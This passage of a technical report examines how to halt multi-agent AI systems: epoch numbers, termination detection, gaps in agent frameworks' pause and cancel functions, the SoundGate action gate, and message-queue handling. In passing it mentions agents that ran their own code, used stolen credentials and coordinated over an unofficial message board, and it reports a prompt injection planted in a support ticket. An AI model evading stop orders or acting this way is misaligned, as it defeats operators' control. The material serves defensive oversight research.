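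As CIOL points out, the 35 seconds exclude the time taken to detect the problem and decide to act. OpenAI can avoid much of that earlier delay by letting a monitor trigger the stop. The Insider reports that a second model monitors the training of each of OpenAI's most advanced models and can stop it through Control Room. Because Control Room can pause jobs as well as end them, staff could also pause the job first and do the review afterwards. In the example, the agents would then take at most 2,450 actions after the decision to pause, but every false alarm would interrupt work that was running properly.

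These numbers count actions and don't estimate harm. Most of the 126,000 actions might be harmless file reads, while a single payment or deletion in the first 35 seconds could cause serious harm. Real agents also act at irregular intervals. One model response can start a script that performs thousands of operations, and these would continue after the model had stopped. Even a 35-second delay is too long for commands that can do serious damage, so the gateway that carries them out should check for a stop order immediately before each one.

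### Old messages and restarted agents

Messages and permissions issued before the stop order can cause trouble long after it. A message may wait in a queue for an hour, and a crashed agent may restart from a saved copy that still contains its old permission.

Epoch numbers let recipients refuse tasks, messages and permissions issued before a stop order. An epoch number is a counter that the system raises at each stop order. Software stamps each item with the current number when issuing it, and the recipient refuses the item if the counter has since risen.

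Suppose the wholesale firm's epoch number is 7 at 10:00. The Writer's message with another batch of invoices carries a 7, and so does the Payer's permission to pay. At 10:06 the operator's stop order raises the number to 8. If the Payer opens the message at 10:08 and tries to pay, the payment gateway rejects the attempt because it carries a 7. If the Payer crashes and restarts at 10:30 from a copy saved at 10:05, its permission still carries a 7, so the gateway rejects that attempt too. The gateway blocks both payments even if the operator never finds the message or notices the restart.

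The gateway must do the comparison, because a restarted Payer has no record of any change to the number while it was down. The gateway must also store the number permanently, because if it restarted from zero after a crash, it would accept every old message. Software that the agents cannot alter must do the stamping, or an agent could write an 8 on its own message.

Raising a single counter for the whole firm would also invalidate the Reporter's permissions, although its report has nothing to do with prices. The firm can avoid this by keeping a separate counter for each job and raising only the counters for the jobs it wants to stop.

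Epoch numbers have two gaps that better engineering inside the firm cannot fully close. The bank doesn't use the firm's numbers, so it will still execute a payment that the Payer scheduled for 18:00. An epoch number also shows only when someone gave a permission, not what information the agent is using. If the operator gives the Payer a new permission stamped 8 while the wrong price is still in the Payer's memory, the next payment will have a valid stamp even though the amount is wrong.

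A gateway that hasn't yet received the new epoch number will keep accepting the old one. To rule this out, the system can use an epoch barrier. It raises the number, requests confirmation from every gateway, queue and store that it will refuse anything older, and treats the old permissions as dead only when all of them have replied. If one gateway is unreachable, the system could wait indefinitely, unless that gateway works under a lease and refuses everything once the lease expires. In that case, the system only has to wait for the expiry.

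The barrier has to include every place where old work could resume. In Zhu and Wang's hypothetical case, those places were a remote worker and an outside provider that held a reservation. The worker can check an epoch number, but the provider probably can't, so the operator would have to cancel the reservation separately and wait for the provider to confirm the cancellation.

### When has all the delegated work ended?

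An epoch barrier can keep old work from starting, but work that began before the stop may still be running. Asking each agent whether it is idle isn't enough to confirm that all work has stopped. The Writer may send a task to its helper and then truthfully report that it is idle. The helper, which hasn't received the task yet, also truthfully reports that it is idle, then starts work when the task arrives.

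Dijkstra and Scholten solved this problem in *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations* (1980). Their method applies to work that begins at one point and spreads by messages, as it does when an orchestrator hands out tasks. Applied to agents, it has four rules:

- each agent counts the tasks it has sent out that the recipients have not yet acknowledged;
- an agent with no work that receives a task remembers the sender and holds back its acknowledgement;
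- an agent that is already holding back an acknowledgement acknowledges any further task at once;
- when an agent has finished its own work and its count is zero, it sends the acknowledgement it held back.

All the work has ended when the orchestrator has nothing left to do and its own count is zero.

In the price list example, the orchestrator gives the Writer a task, so the orchestrator's count is 1. The Writer asks the helper to plan next month's orders, and the helper asks a further agent for stock levels, so the Writer and the helper also each have a count of 1. The Writer finishes its list at 10:00, but it can't acknowledge the orchestrator's task until the helper acknowledges the Writer's request. When the stock agent finishes, it acknowledges the helper's request. The helper can then finish and acknowledge the Writer's request, which lets the Writer acknowledge the orchestrator's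 task. At 10:06, an orchestrator that followed these rules would still have had a count of 1, although the Writer had been idle for six minutes.

If every agent follows the rules, the method never reports that work has ended before it has. An agent that is still working withholds an acknowledgement, so the agent waiting for it must withhold its own, and so on up to the orchestrator. A task still in transit has the same effect because its sender has already counted it as unacknowledged. The method requires one acknowledgement for every task.

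If an agent crashes before sending its acknowledgement, the orchestrator's count never reaches zero. This is the safer kind of error because the operator sees unfinished work and has to find out what happened to it. It would be dangerous for the software to send the acknowledgement automatically whenever it kills an agent, because killing the Writer would then make its branch appear finished while the helper was still working.

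Dijkstra and Scholten also assume that an idle agent becomes active only when it receives a message that the method counts. A timer can start an agent without such a message, but the software can treat a scheduled job as an outstanding task until it has run or been cancelled. Unplanned channels are harder to deal with. In July, a file on the agents' message board could set another agent to work without an official task. The method would not have counted those messages, so its report that the work had ended would have been unreliable until someone closed the board.

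The method detects when work has ended but doesn't end it. If agents keep handing out new tasks, the count may never reach zero, so the operator first has to prevent new work from starting. UK AISI's *Control Channel* describes separate commands for this in Inspect, the software that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models. "Drain" prevents new test items from starting but lets those under way finish. "Pause" also prevents new items from starting and can hold those under way as well. "Cancel" ends a running task. The count can fall to zero by itself after a drain, but not after a pause that holds work under way, because the paused work still exists and may resume.

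A partial halt needs separate counts for each job. Suppose the helper is planning orders for the Writer when the Reporter asks it to compute a table. Under the third rule, it acknowledges the Reporter's request at once, although it hasn't begun the table. A single set of counts can therefore show that all work has ended, but not that the work for one agent has. With separate counts, the operator can confirm that all the work the Writer started has finished while the Reporter carries on. Tomašev and colleagues call for distributed computation that people can interrupt as a whole, which requires a record of this kind.

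## Do the stop functions of agent frameworks hold back actions already under way?

Most developers build their agents on a framework and rely on its stop functions instead of writing their own. These functions usually let them pause a run until a human approves an action, cancel the run, or limit how long it may take. In *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026, Khan tested whether these functions hold back external actions in six widely used open-source frameworks. Each framework let through some action that an operator would have expected it to stop.

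Khan tested the four guarantees listed in the first section and defined before each run what would count as a violation:

- during a pause, an action on a parallel branch goes through before the human has answered;
- an action has already happened when its rejection arrives;
- after a run resumes, something it did before the pause happens again;
- the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, and an action takes effect later.

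The test programs were small workflows with no AI model. Each made the same calls every time and wrote a log entry where a real system would have sent a payment or an e-mail. Any failure therefore had to come from the framework rather than from an unusual choice by a model. Khan ran every test in at least three computing environments and got the same results in each.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during a pause | Action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
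|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs on its own thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on its own thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on its own thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on its own thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | It lands before the caller hears of the timeout |

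The table has no column for rejection because its results match those for the parallel action. Once the action has gone through during the pause, a rejection comes too late to stop it. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the table covers five designs rather than six. CrewAI can't fail the approval test because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, when feedback can't prevent an irreversible action.

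### A letter that leaves during the pause

Suppose the wholesale firm's orchestrator plans two actions for the same step. The Payer will pay a large invoice, and the Mailer will tell the supplier that the money is on its way. The firm has put an approval step in front of the payment and assumes that the whole run will wait for it. The run then goes as follows:

1. The framework starts the Payer and the Mailer at the same time.
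2. The Payer reaches the approval step and pauses.
3. The Mailer has no approval step on its own branch, so it sends the letter.
4. The framework shows the operator the request to approve the payment.
5. The operator rejects it. The firm pays nothing, but the supplier has a letter announcing the money.

A faster operator wouldn't help, because in every failure of this kind that Khan recorded, the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could have delivered an answer.

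Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step, to test which actions execute despite the pause. LangGraph works in rounds. It starts everything that is ready, waits until each piece has finished or paused, and then starts the next round. All 577 actions scheduled in the same round as the pause executed. None of the 331 scheduled for a later round did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval step on its own branch.

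A separate test on the forum of LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, showed the same pattern. In the thread *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, someone replying to MSJavaScript paused one branch and saw that an independent branch ran its first action but didn't run its second until the pause ended.

The firm can therefore avoid the problem in LangGraph by placing the letter after the payment's approval step. It could also raise an error instead of pausing. According to an answer to gui in *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, LangGraph never cancels parallel branches because of a pause, but it does cancel them when one branch fails with an error. According to the same answer, the cancellation comes only after the check has returned its verdict, and some output may already have reached the user by then. The Mailer could also have sent the letter by that point.

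### A payment that goes out twice

Suppose the Payer's program pays a deposit and then asks for approval to pay the rest. Both actions are in one node, LangGraph's unit of work. When the operator approves, LangGraph runs the whole node again, so the program pays the deposit a second time.

LangChain tells developers that any code before the pause runs again when a run resumes, and someone answering in the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* calls this intentional. LangChain's *durable execution* guide recommends putting every external action in a "task", whose result LangGraph saves and retrieves on resume, so that completed actions aren't repeated. But according to the answer to MSJavaScript, a task that started without finishing may run again. A payment on its way to the bank when the run stops could be in this state.

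LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK passed this test because they keep completed work when a run resumes, so a framework can be designed to avoid repeating it.

Saved results help only if the framework saves them in the right order. According to LangChain, LangGraph's "sync" mode writes every checkpoint before continuing. Khan reported a defect in this mode. After a crash at the same point during saving, one machine repeated a completed action and another didn't. Khan writes that several other developers reproduced the repetition and that three proposed code changes would fix the order.

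### Actions that outlive a cancellation or a timeout

Cancelling a run stops the program that is waiting for a tool, but not necessarily the tool itself. If the tool runs on its own thread, which executes alongside the main program, the cancellation may never reach it. The tool could then send a payment to the bank, for example, even after the caller receives confirmation that the run has ended. Khan calls such an action an orphan.

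Whether a stop function halts an action already under way can depend on details that an operator never sees. LangGraph and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks cancelled a tool cleanly when its code ran in Python's asynchronous mode, which gives the main program regular chances to interrupt it, but failed to cancel the same tool when it ran on a thread. LangGraph.js failed to cancel even the asynchronous version, because JavaScript cannot interrupt this kind of work once it has begun.

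An action that finishes after its run is cancelled can also be repeated. An answer to CxyZyr in *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution* explains that LangGraph saves progress only between steps, so a run cancelled mid-step repeats that step when it resumes. If the thread completes the 13th payment after the cancellation, resuming the run could send that payment again.

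Common agent protocols offer no stronger guarantee of cancellation. Zhan and colleagues note that Agent2Agent describes cancellation only as an attempt, and that the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, allows the receiver to ignore a cancellation request.

A late action after a timeout is similar, but it may be more likely to cause a double payment because programs often retry after a timeout. Suppose the Payer has 30 seconds to complete a payment and the bank is slow. After 30 seconds the framework reports a timeout, and the orchestrator sends the payment again. The original payment goes through at 34 seconds, and then the repeat goes through too.

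The frameworks differ most on timeouts. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program. Their failures reflect this common workaround as much as the frameworks themselves. In OpenAI's software, the time limit can't be set on a tool that the software couldn't interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem while building the agent. CrewAI waits for the tool to finish and then reports the timeout. The tool does nothing further after the report, but an operator who reads "timed out" may well assume that the action never happened.

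Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records each completed step so that long-running programs can survive crashes. Temporal didn't repeat the action, even after a forced restart. The other problems remained, although Temporal doesn't guarantee that an approval on one branch will make the others wait. A tool that regularly reported back to Temporal detected the cancellation and took no action, while one that didn't report back acted anyway.

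### How often does it matter?

With a single agent, an action can still run during a pause only if the model requests several tool calls at once. Khan measured how often five models did this on ten purpose-written tasks, with 100 runs per task. In the runs where GPT-4o requested a risky action, it requested a harmless lookup at the same time in 14% of cases, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates varied widely by task. GPT-4o's was 75% on a clean-up task and 0% on a transfer task, where Claude's was 34%.

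Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never combined the calls, but this result is misleading because Khan reached them through an intermediary service, over which they never combined two harmless lookups either. Through other connections, Llama combined the calls 8% of the time, a newer Gemini model 2% and a newer DeepSeek model 0%.

Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran three tasks that tended to produce the combination. The risky action executed during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which a model combined the calls. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of the 215, Llama for 56, Claude for 26 and DeepSeek for none.

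The 215 runs are weaker evidence than they seem because the test workflow partly determined the outcome. The models combined the risky action with harmless lookups, but the workflow put the approval step on one branch and the risky action on another, so the action didn't wait for approval. The experiment therefore measures how often models combine calls in a workflow where doing so is dangerous, not how often a refund with its own approval step would go out unapproved. In the random workflows, none of the actions behind the approval step ran early.

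The models were more orderly on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o and Claude often looked up several things at once but mostly made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns with a risky action also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns with a risky action, and Claude never did.

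This habit disappears when a job calls for two separate actions. Khan gave GPT-4o five such jobs, including deploying software and notifying people about it, and the model requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. Paying a supplier and announcing the payment is a job of this kind. In τ-bench, 39% of the shop tasks and 30% of the airline tasks also require at least two changes.

An attacker can also cause the combination. When Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside other calls in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none.

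These rates come mostly from older models, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would combine calls. In a multi-agent system, how often a model does this may not matter much, because an orchestrator that starts the Payer and the Mailer in parallel creates the dangerous situation even if each agent requests only one action at a time.

Khan also found 13 public reports of such problems from users of these frameworks. Six concern repeated actions, five concern parallel approvals and two concern cancellation. None of the five reports on parallel approvals describes an action that went through while someone was deciding on it, though a user might not notice that. The reports show that developers run into the other failures in practice, but not how often, because there is no count of successful runs to compare them with.

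### Are these faults or features?

The frameworks' maintainers do not appear to have responded publicly to the study. LangGraph's issue tracker shows that its maintainers know of part of the problem. They have an open request to improve how the framework handles several simultaneous pauses, and they have merged a partial fix. They also closed three related bugs in January 2026. The forum answer to gui describes the parallel behaviour as normal, since a pause is for waiting on a human and is not a cancellation.

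Khan accepts that some of these behaviours may be deliberate, but objects that names such as "approval" and "cancel" lead operators to expect more than the functions deliver. The objection seems fair for cancellation, where an operator sees a confirmation and money still leaves the account. It is less convincing for repetition in LangGraph, because LangChain documents the behaviour and explains how to avoid it.

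The study is a preprint by a single author, Khan, who designed both the tests and the proposed repair. LangChain's documentation and the forum test provide independent support for the findings on LangGraph. A LlamaIndex user also independently reported a workflow that ran to completion after being cancelled or timing out. The results for the other frameworks rest largely on Khan's tests.

### A gate for every external action

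Khan argues that a framework has only three options when one of several parallel branches needs approval. It can make the other branches wait, which loses much of the speed gained by running them in parallel. It can let them act during the pause, or it can decide on each action separately, just before it happens. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* similarly concludes that software that checks for a stop order only once per step can let a tool start after the order is given, and that checking before every tool start prevents this.

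Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, makes the decision in a separate program outside the framework. Before each external action, the tool sends SoundGate the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, such as "pay invoice 13", and a note on whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the repeat.
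3. If a human has rejected this action, it refuses again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

The tool may act only after a release. In the example, the firm would mark both the payment and the letter as needing approval. The Mailer's branch would still run during the pause, but SoundGate would hold the letter. If the Payer repeated its deposit on resume, SoundGate would recognise the key and refuse the repeat. It would also refuse an action from a thread that survived a cancellation, unless it had already released that action. The first rule works much like an epoch number.

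A hold applies to only one action, so agents can keep reading and calculating. They may make plans based on information that is out of date by the time the human decides, but any resulting action must also pass through SoundGate.

The rule against repeats depends on well-chosen keys. If the Payer's software generated a new key for each attempt, SoundGate would treat a repeated payment as a new one. If the software used "pay supplier" as the key for two different invoices, SoundGate would refuse the second payment, but that error would at least be visible.

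The same rule can also leave a bill unpaid. Suppose SoundGate releases the 13th payment and the Payer crashes before contacting the bank. When the Payer tries again, SoundGate refuses to release it again because it has already done so. The rule guards against paying twice but creates a risk of not paying at all, so the firm still has to compare its ledger with the bank's records.

### What SoundGate costs and what Khan has verified

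None of the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate let the risky action through. SoundGate also blocked the failures that Khan had found in each of the six frameworks. To test whether it interfered with legitimate work, Khan ran 20 of τ-bench's shop tasks with automatic approval, and SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent requested. The agent's success differed with and without SoundGate on eight tasks, and on three of those it did better with SoundGate. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect on success.

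The delay is negligible for most external actions. In the τ-bench runs, the median delay was 1.1 milliseconds per change, in tasks that took more than half a minute. Writing each decision to disk before answering takes longer, typically 7 to 11 milliseconds. In this mode, SoundGate handled about 12,000 requests a second from 128 simultaneous clients. The previous section's 700 hypothetical agents, which together take 70 actions a second, would add little load.

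SoundGate writes to disk so that a crash doesn't erase its refusals. Khan killed the program during a run, and after the restart it still blocked repeated actions and actions from cancelled runs. It doesn't save actions waiting for approval, so the tools have to resubmit them. Tools must not act while SoundGate is down, so the arrangement is fail-closed, like OpenAI's Control Room.

If an operator never answers, an action can stay on hold indefinitely. Khan solved this by adding a small program that rejects a held action after a deadline. In the test, a late approval could not revive the rejected action.

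Khan checked the decision rules more thoroughly than is usual for such software. A program searched about 75 million possible states of a small system with a few runs and actions and found no violation. A mathematical proof covers any number of runs and actions. Both apply to a simplified model of SoundGate, so Khan also ran the same 12 million operations on the model and the real code, and the results always matched.

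The checks uncovered two errors, which Khan corrected. One could have released a held action twice if a tool resubmitted it without the note that it needed approval. The checks are good evidence that the rules now work as intended, but they don't prove that the running program does, because it also depends on the operating system, the disk and software libraries.

### No way around the gate

None of SoundGate's guarantees cover an action that doesn't pass through it. A developer can connect a tool with a 22-line Python wrapper, but finding every tool that can act on the outside world is a larger job. If the firm forgets one that can contact the bank, payments through that tool will go out unchecked. Khan provides a program that searches the code for direct calls to such tools, but it misses indirect ones.

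It is safer to have the operating system block a tool's network access to everything except SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it, instead of acting unnoticed. But a blocked tool can't reach the bank even after a release, so a trusted program outside the block would have to make the payment.

A network block doesn't stop a tool from writing to a shared file that another program acts on, or from passing data directly to a program on the same machine. Khan tested three such channels and blocked them all with a further restriction in the operating system. A firm would have to apply such a restriction to every tool that has these channels, while still allowing access to the files the tool needs.

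Khan also assumes that the software around each tool honestly submits its actions, so SoundGate alone would not have contained the July agents, which ran their own code and used stolen credentials. A network block might have contained them if they couldn't change it.

Actions with several stages need more than one request. A payment may begin with an authorisation, which reserves the money, and end with a capture, which collects it. If the operator approves the authorisation and rejects the capture, the money stays reserved until someone cancels the authorisation.

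SoundGate also can't check whether an action is a good idea. In the price list example, small invoices need no approval, and stopping the Writer at 10:06 doesn't cancel the Payer's run, so SoundGate would release the remaining 17 payments, including any at the wrong price.

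## What should happen to queued messages and unfinished checks?

When the operator stops the Writer at 10:06, the Payer still has a message waiting in its queue and the Checker is halfway down the price list. A payment gateway that compares epoch numbers will refuse any payment based on the old message. Someone still has to decide what to do with the message, because most of the invoices in it may be correct and the suppliers expect their money, and how far to rely on the Checker's verdict if it arrives after the stop order.

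### Four ways to treat a queue

An operator can do four things with waiting messages:

- delete them;
- hold them, so that the queue keeps its messages but delivers none;
- drain the queue, so that nothing new enters and the agents work through what is there;
- mark every message sent before the stop order, so that recipients set the marked ones aside for later sorting and carry on with new ones.

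| Treatment | Safety | Healthy work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes waiting messages, but not those an agent already has | Lost together with the bad messages | Lost |
| Hold | Keeps waiting messages from agents, but doesn't affect those already delivered | Delayed until release | Kept |
| Drain | Lets every bad message take effect | Finishes | Only the logs of finished work remain |
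| Mark | Depends on every recipient checking the mark | New work continues, old work waits for sorting | Kept, and separated into old and new |

Draining is the worst choice for the Payer, which would pay the remaining 17 invoices and then the further batch, including any with the wrong price. Draining suits a queue that the error cannot have reached, such as the Reporter's.

Deleting queued messages destroys evidence that the operator may need later. The message in the Payer's queue shows which invoices the Writer had passed on, and so which suppliers are still waiting to be paid. Huawei Cloud's *Clearing Messages in a RabbitMQ Queue* warns that nobody can restore cleared messages. OpenAI's rebuild of its package repository in July erased the agents' first message board in the same way.

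Holding queued work is usually the best first step because the operator can reverse it. The main drawback is delay, since held invoices may become overdue. A long hold can also end in deletion if the queue has a time limit. RabbitMQ, a widely used message queue, lets developers set a time after which the server discards a waiting message. Holding also helps if the firm uses Dijkstra and Scholten's method to detect when work has ended, because a held task correctly counts as outstanding, whereas a deleted one can leave its sender waiting for an acknowledgement that never comes.

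Marking keeps more of the system running, but developers have to prepare for it. According to RabbitMQ's *Consumer Acknowledgements and Publisher Confirms*, a program can reject a message without returning it to the queue. If developers have set up a "dead letter exchange", RabbitMQ passes the message to it, and the exchange can route the message to a separate queue. Without one, RabbitMQ discards the message, so an agent trying to set it aside would delete it.

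These properties suggest that the firm should first hold the whole queue, then sort the messages, release the healthy ones, and delete the rest only after saving a copy. This order is based on how queues work, not on a test that compared the four treatments. However, no treatment of waiting actions could have prevented many of the preventable harmful actions in Zhan and colleagues' workflow tests, because agents had issued almost none of them by the time of the alert.

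### Why emptying a queue misses messages

A message can be in the queue, with a worker (a program that takes messages from the queue), or on its way between the two. RabbitMQ's *Reliability Guide* notes that when a connection fails, messages may be in network buffers, travelling over the network or partly decoded. The command that empties a queue removes only the messages still in it.

To avoid losing work, RabbitMQ normally keeps a copy of each message it delivers until the worker acknowledges it. The command that empties a queue skips every message still awaiting acknowledgement. KubeMQ's *Purge Queue* documentation describes the same limit in another queue product.

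If a worker's connection closes before it acknowledges a message, RabbitMQ requeues the message and may deliver it to another worker. This is useful when a machine crashes, but during an emergency halt it can restart work the operator wanted to end.

Suppose the firm runs a second copy of the Payer as a reserve, and each copy acknowledges a batch only after paying every invoice in it:

1. At 10:01 RabbitMQ delivers the message with the 30 invoices to the first Payer and keeps a copy.
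2. At 10:06 the operator empties the queue. This deletes the further batch but not the first message, which is awaiting acknowledgement.
3. The first Payer keeps paying, so the operator kills it. Its connection closes.
4. RabbitMQ returns the message to its original position if it can, and delivers it to the second Payer.
5. The second Payer starts at invoice 1. It pays the first 12 suppliers again, and possibly the 13th.

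The operator stopped the first Payer when it had 17 of the 30 invoices left, then started a second Payer that has all 30 to process. RabbitMQ labels the message as redelivered, but the label doesn't show how much of the batch the first Payer had completed. The second Payer's program could refuse labelled batches until someone has compared the ledger with the bank's records.

RabbitMQ may also redeliver the messages late, since it needs time to detect that a worker has gone. An operator who checks the queue in the meantime sees no waiting messages and may conclude that the danger has passed. In *How do I have RabbitMQ redeliver unacknowledged messages?* (2017), a user killed one of two workers and reported that the other did not receive the killed worker's messages. The thread doesn't establish the cause, but the reply pointed to the guide on heartbeats, the regular signals that show whether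 a connection is still alive.

RabbitMQ also has an automatic mode, which treats a message as delivered as soon as it is sent. In this mode, killing the Payer causes no redelivery, but the queue no longer has a record of the 17 unpaid invoices. RabbitMQ's documentation describes the mode as unsafe and not suitable for all workloads.

The firm should first make the payment gateway refuse old permissions and then disconnect every worker on the queue. Only then can it safely move the queued messages elsewhere. In *How remove messages which must be ack*, a user wanted to clear every message without disturbing the workers. MK, a RabbitMQ engineer, answered that nobody can remove unacknowledged messages. The user would have to close the workers' connections, so that the messages returned to the queue, and then empty it. But if the second Payer is still connected, or the first one reconnects, either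 may receive a returned message before the firm empties the queue.

Ending a worker's subscription may not stop its work immediately either. In RabbitMQ, this doesn't affect messages already delivered, and more can arrive before the server confirms the request.

A setting called prefetch limits how many unacknowledged messages a worker may have at once, and therefore how many messages emptying the queue can miss. According to RabbitMQ, values from 100 to 300 usually give the best throughput, while a value of 1 slows delivery significantly. If the 700 hypothetical agents each had 100 messages, emptying the queue could miss 70,000 of them. With a prefetch of 1, it could miss at most 700. The slower delivery probably matters less for agents, whose tasks often take minutes, than for programs that handle thousands of messages a second.

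### A marker between old and new messages

To sort a queue, the operator needs to know which messages agents sent before the stop order and whether any of those are still in transit. Checking whether each queue is empty can be misleading, as can checking whether each agent is idle. Zhu and Wang note that a message may be in transit between two providers whose queues are both empty.

Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), solved this problem for programs that communicate only by messages. Their method uses a marker, a special message that separates earlier messages from later ones. It has two rules:

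- When an agent records its own state, it sends a marker down each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else.
- When an agent receives its first marker, it records its own state and notes that channel as empty. For every other incoming channel, it notes the messages that arrive after it recorded its state and before that channel's marker.

Suppose the stop order comes while the Writer is still sending batches of invoices. The orchestrator can send messages to the Writer and the Payer, the Writer can send to the Payer, and the Payer can send reports to the orchestrator.

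1. The orchestrator records its state and sends a marker to each of the other two.
2. Before its marker arrives, the Writer sends batch A to the Payer. The Payer sends the orchestrator a report that it has paid invoice 12.
3. The Payer receives the orchestrator's marker. It records that it has paid 12 invoices, notes the orchestrator's channel as empty, and sends a marker to the orchestrator.
4. Batch A reaches the Payer. The Payer has recorded its state but has no marker from the Writer yet, so it notes batch A as in transit.
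5. The Writer receives the orchestrator's marker. It records that it has sent batch A, notes the orchestrator's channel as empty, sends a marker to the Payer, and then sends batch B.
6. The Payer receives the Writer's marker and closes its record of that channel, which contains only batch A. Batch B arrives afterwards, so the Payer knows it is new.
7. The orchestrator receives the Payer's report and then the Payer's marker, so it notes the report as in transit.

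The combined record shows 12 invoices paid, and one batch and one report in transit. It counts every message exactly once.

Chandy and Lamport designed the method to observe a running system without altering it, so it doesn't stop anything. The firm could extend the method to a halt by adding a rule that an agent does no further work once it has recorded its state. The Writer would then never send batch B, and the record would describe the state in which the agents had stopped. The bank sends no markers, so the Payer would still have to record the 13th payment as "unknown".

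Without the extra rule, the agents keep working during the recording, and the combined state may never have existed at any single moment. Chandy and Lamport prove only that the system could have reached the recorded state from its state when the recording began, and could have gone on from there to its state when the recording ended. The record is therefore reliable for facts that stay true once they become true, such as "all the work has ended", but not for "batch A is still in transit", because the Payer may have paid the batch by the time anyone reads the record.

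### Where the marker method fails

The proof assumes that channels lose nothing, deliver messages in the order sent, and take a finite time. A chain of channels must also lead from an agent that starts the recording to every other agent. Agent systems can break these assumptions in several ways:

- RabbitMQ may redeliver an old message after the marker has passed, so the recipient would take it for a new one.
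- If two copies of the Payer share a queue, only one of them receives the marker.
- Agents that share a file exchange information without sending a message. The firm would have to treat the file store as a participant that records its own state and passes on markers.
- A crashed agent passes on no markers, so the recording never finishes.
- A channel that nobody knows about, like the message board in July, gets no marker.

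The method also needs one marker for every channel. According to a lecture from Princeton University (2019), the recording ends only when every process has received a marker on all its incoming channels. A system of 700 agents would need 489,300 markers if every agent could write directly to all the others, but 1,398 if all messages went through one of the agents acting as an orchestrator.

Epoch numbers work even when messages arrive out of order, because each message has its own number. The receiver can recognize an old message when it arrives, but can't tell from the number whether more are on the way. A marker on an ordered channel separates old messages from new ones and also shows that no more old messages will follow on that channel. An operator who wants to resume work needs to know which messages are old and whether more could still arrive.

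Where a queue doesn't keep messages in order, the system can count them instead. Zhu and Wang match each transfer between providers with a final acknowledgement. Their method reports "indeterminate" if any evidence is missing, and a timeout never changes that to a success. They tested it in 17 simulated scenarios, and all had the expected outcome. In three runs that relied on cancelling the task or withdrawing its permission centrally, an already scheduled action still went through. In four others, a check at the point of action blocked it, including after a restart and when an outdated process made the attempt. This supports checking old work where it would take effect, although simulations can't show how often real providers would cooperate.

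Zhan and colleagues also count a message as pending until its recipient accepts it, even if the sender has finished. Their system enforces a hold at the recipient, so it doesn't have to intercept the message in transit.

### Three endings for the Checker

The Checker started under epoch number 7, comparing version 1 of the price list with the suppliers' quotes. The stop order raises the number to 8. At 10:08 someone puts a corrected list, version 2, in the store. The orchestrator will release the large invoices when the list passes, so whether money leaves the firm depends on how the orchestrator records the Checker's result.

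**The stop interrupts the Checker.** Half the list has no result. If the orchestrator checks only for a "fail", it finds none and releases the large invoices. If it records the operator's interruption as a "fail", an agent may search the list for an error that doesn't exist. The orchestrator therefore needs a third value, "no result", for which it releases nothing and reports no error. An unfinished check counts as not passed, even if all the lines compared so far were correct.

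OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* says that sensitive cybersecurity actions should likewise fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable. OpenAI also has a setting that raises an error when an automatic check fails to run properly, and handles this separately from a check that finds a violation.

A related test gives some support to treating missing results as "not passed". Zhan and colleagues overloaded their system with 63 agents until its records fell up to 91 seconds behind. In 22 runs, it never declared the fault contained and never released a hold too early. However, in 21 of those runs, harmful actions got through after the alert but before the records arrived, and the rule can't undo those actions.

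**The Checker reports a pass at 10:10.** It compared only a sample of lines and missed the bad one. If its message reads only "price list: pass", the orchestrator may apply the pass to version 2, which the Checker has not checked. The message therefore has to identify the version that was checked, for example with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file.

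Checking the version alone isn't enough. If nobody had corrected the list yet, the version in the pass would match the one in the store, and the orchestrator would release the large invoices. The epoch number prevents this because the pass carries a 7 and the current number is 8.

The epoch number isn't enough by itself either. Suppose a new check of version 2 starts under epoch 8, and someone changes a price before the check ends. The pass has the current epoch number but refers to a list that no longer exists. A pass should therefore release something only if both its version and its epoch number are current.

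The software has to stamp each check with the epoch number when the check begins. If it stamped the verdict on arrival, the Checker's 10:10 pass would get epoch number 8. The pass should also include the version of the quotes used, since a correct comparison with outdated quotes proves little.

**The Checker reports a fail at 10:10.** A late fail can't release anything, so the orchestrator can accept it despite its old number. The fail should block version 1 until a person overturns it, but it should not affect version 2. The operator should read it because it may identify a line that nobody had noticed.

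The rules for passes and fails come from the example, and no experiment on checks of agent output supports them directly. The closest evidence for the rule on passes is Khan's tests of SoundGate, in which a late approval could not revive an action that the software had rejected after a deadline. The new epoch number invalidates sound passes as well as bad ones, so the firm has to repeat checks that take about ten minutes each. Using a separate counter for each job limits the repeated checks to the price work.

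### Stored passes

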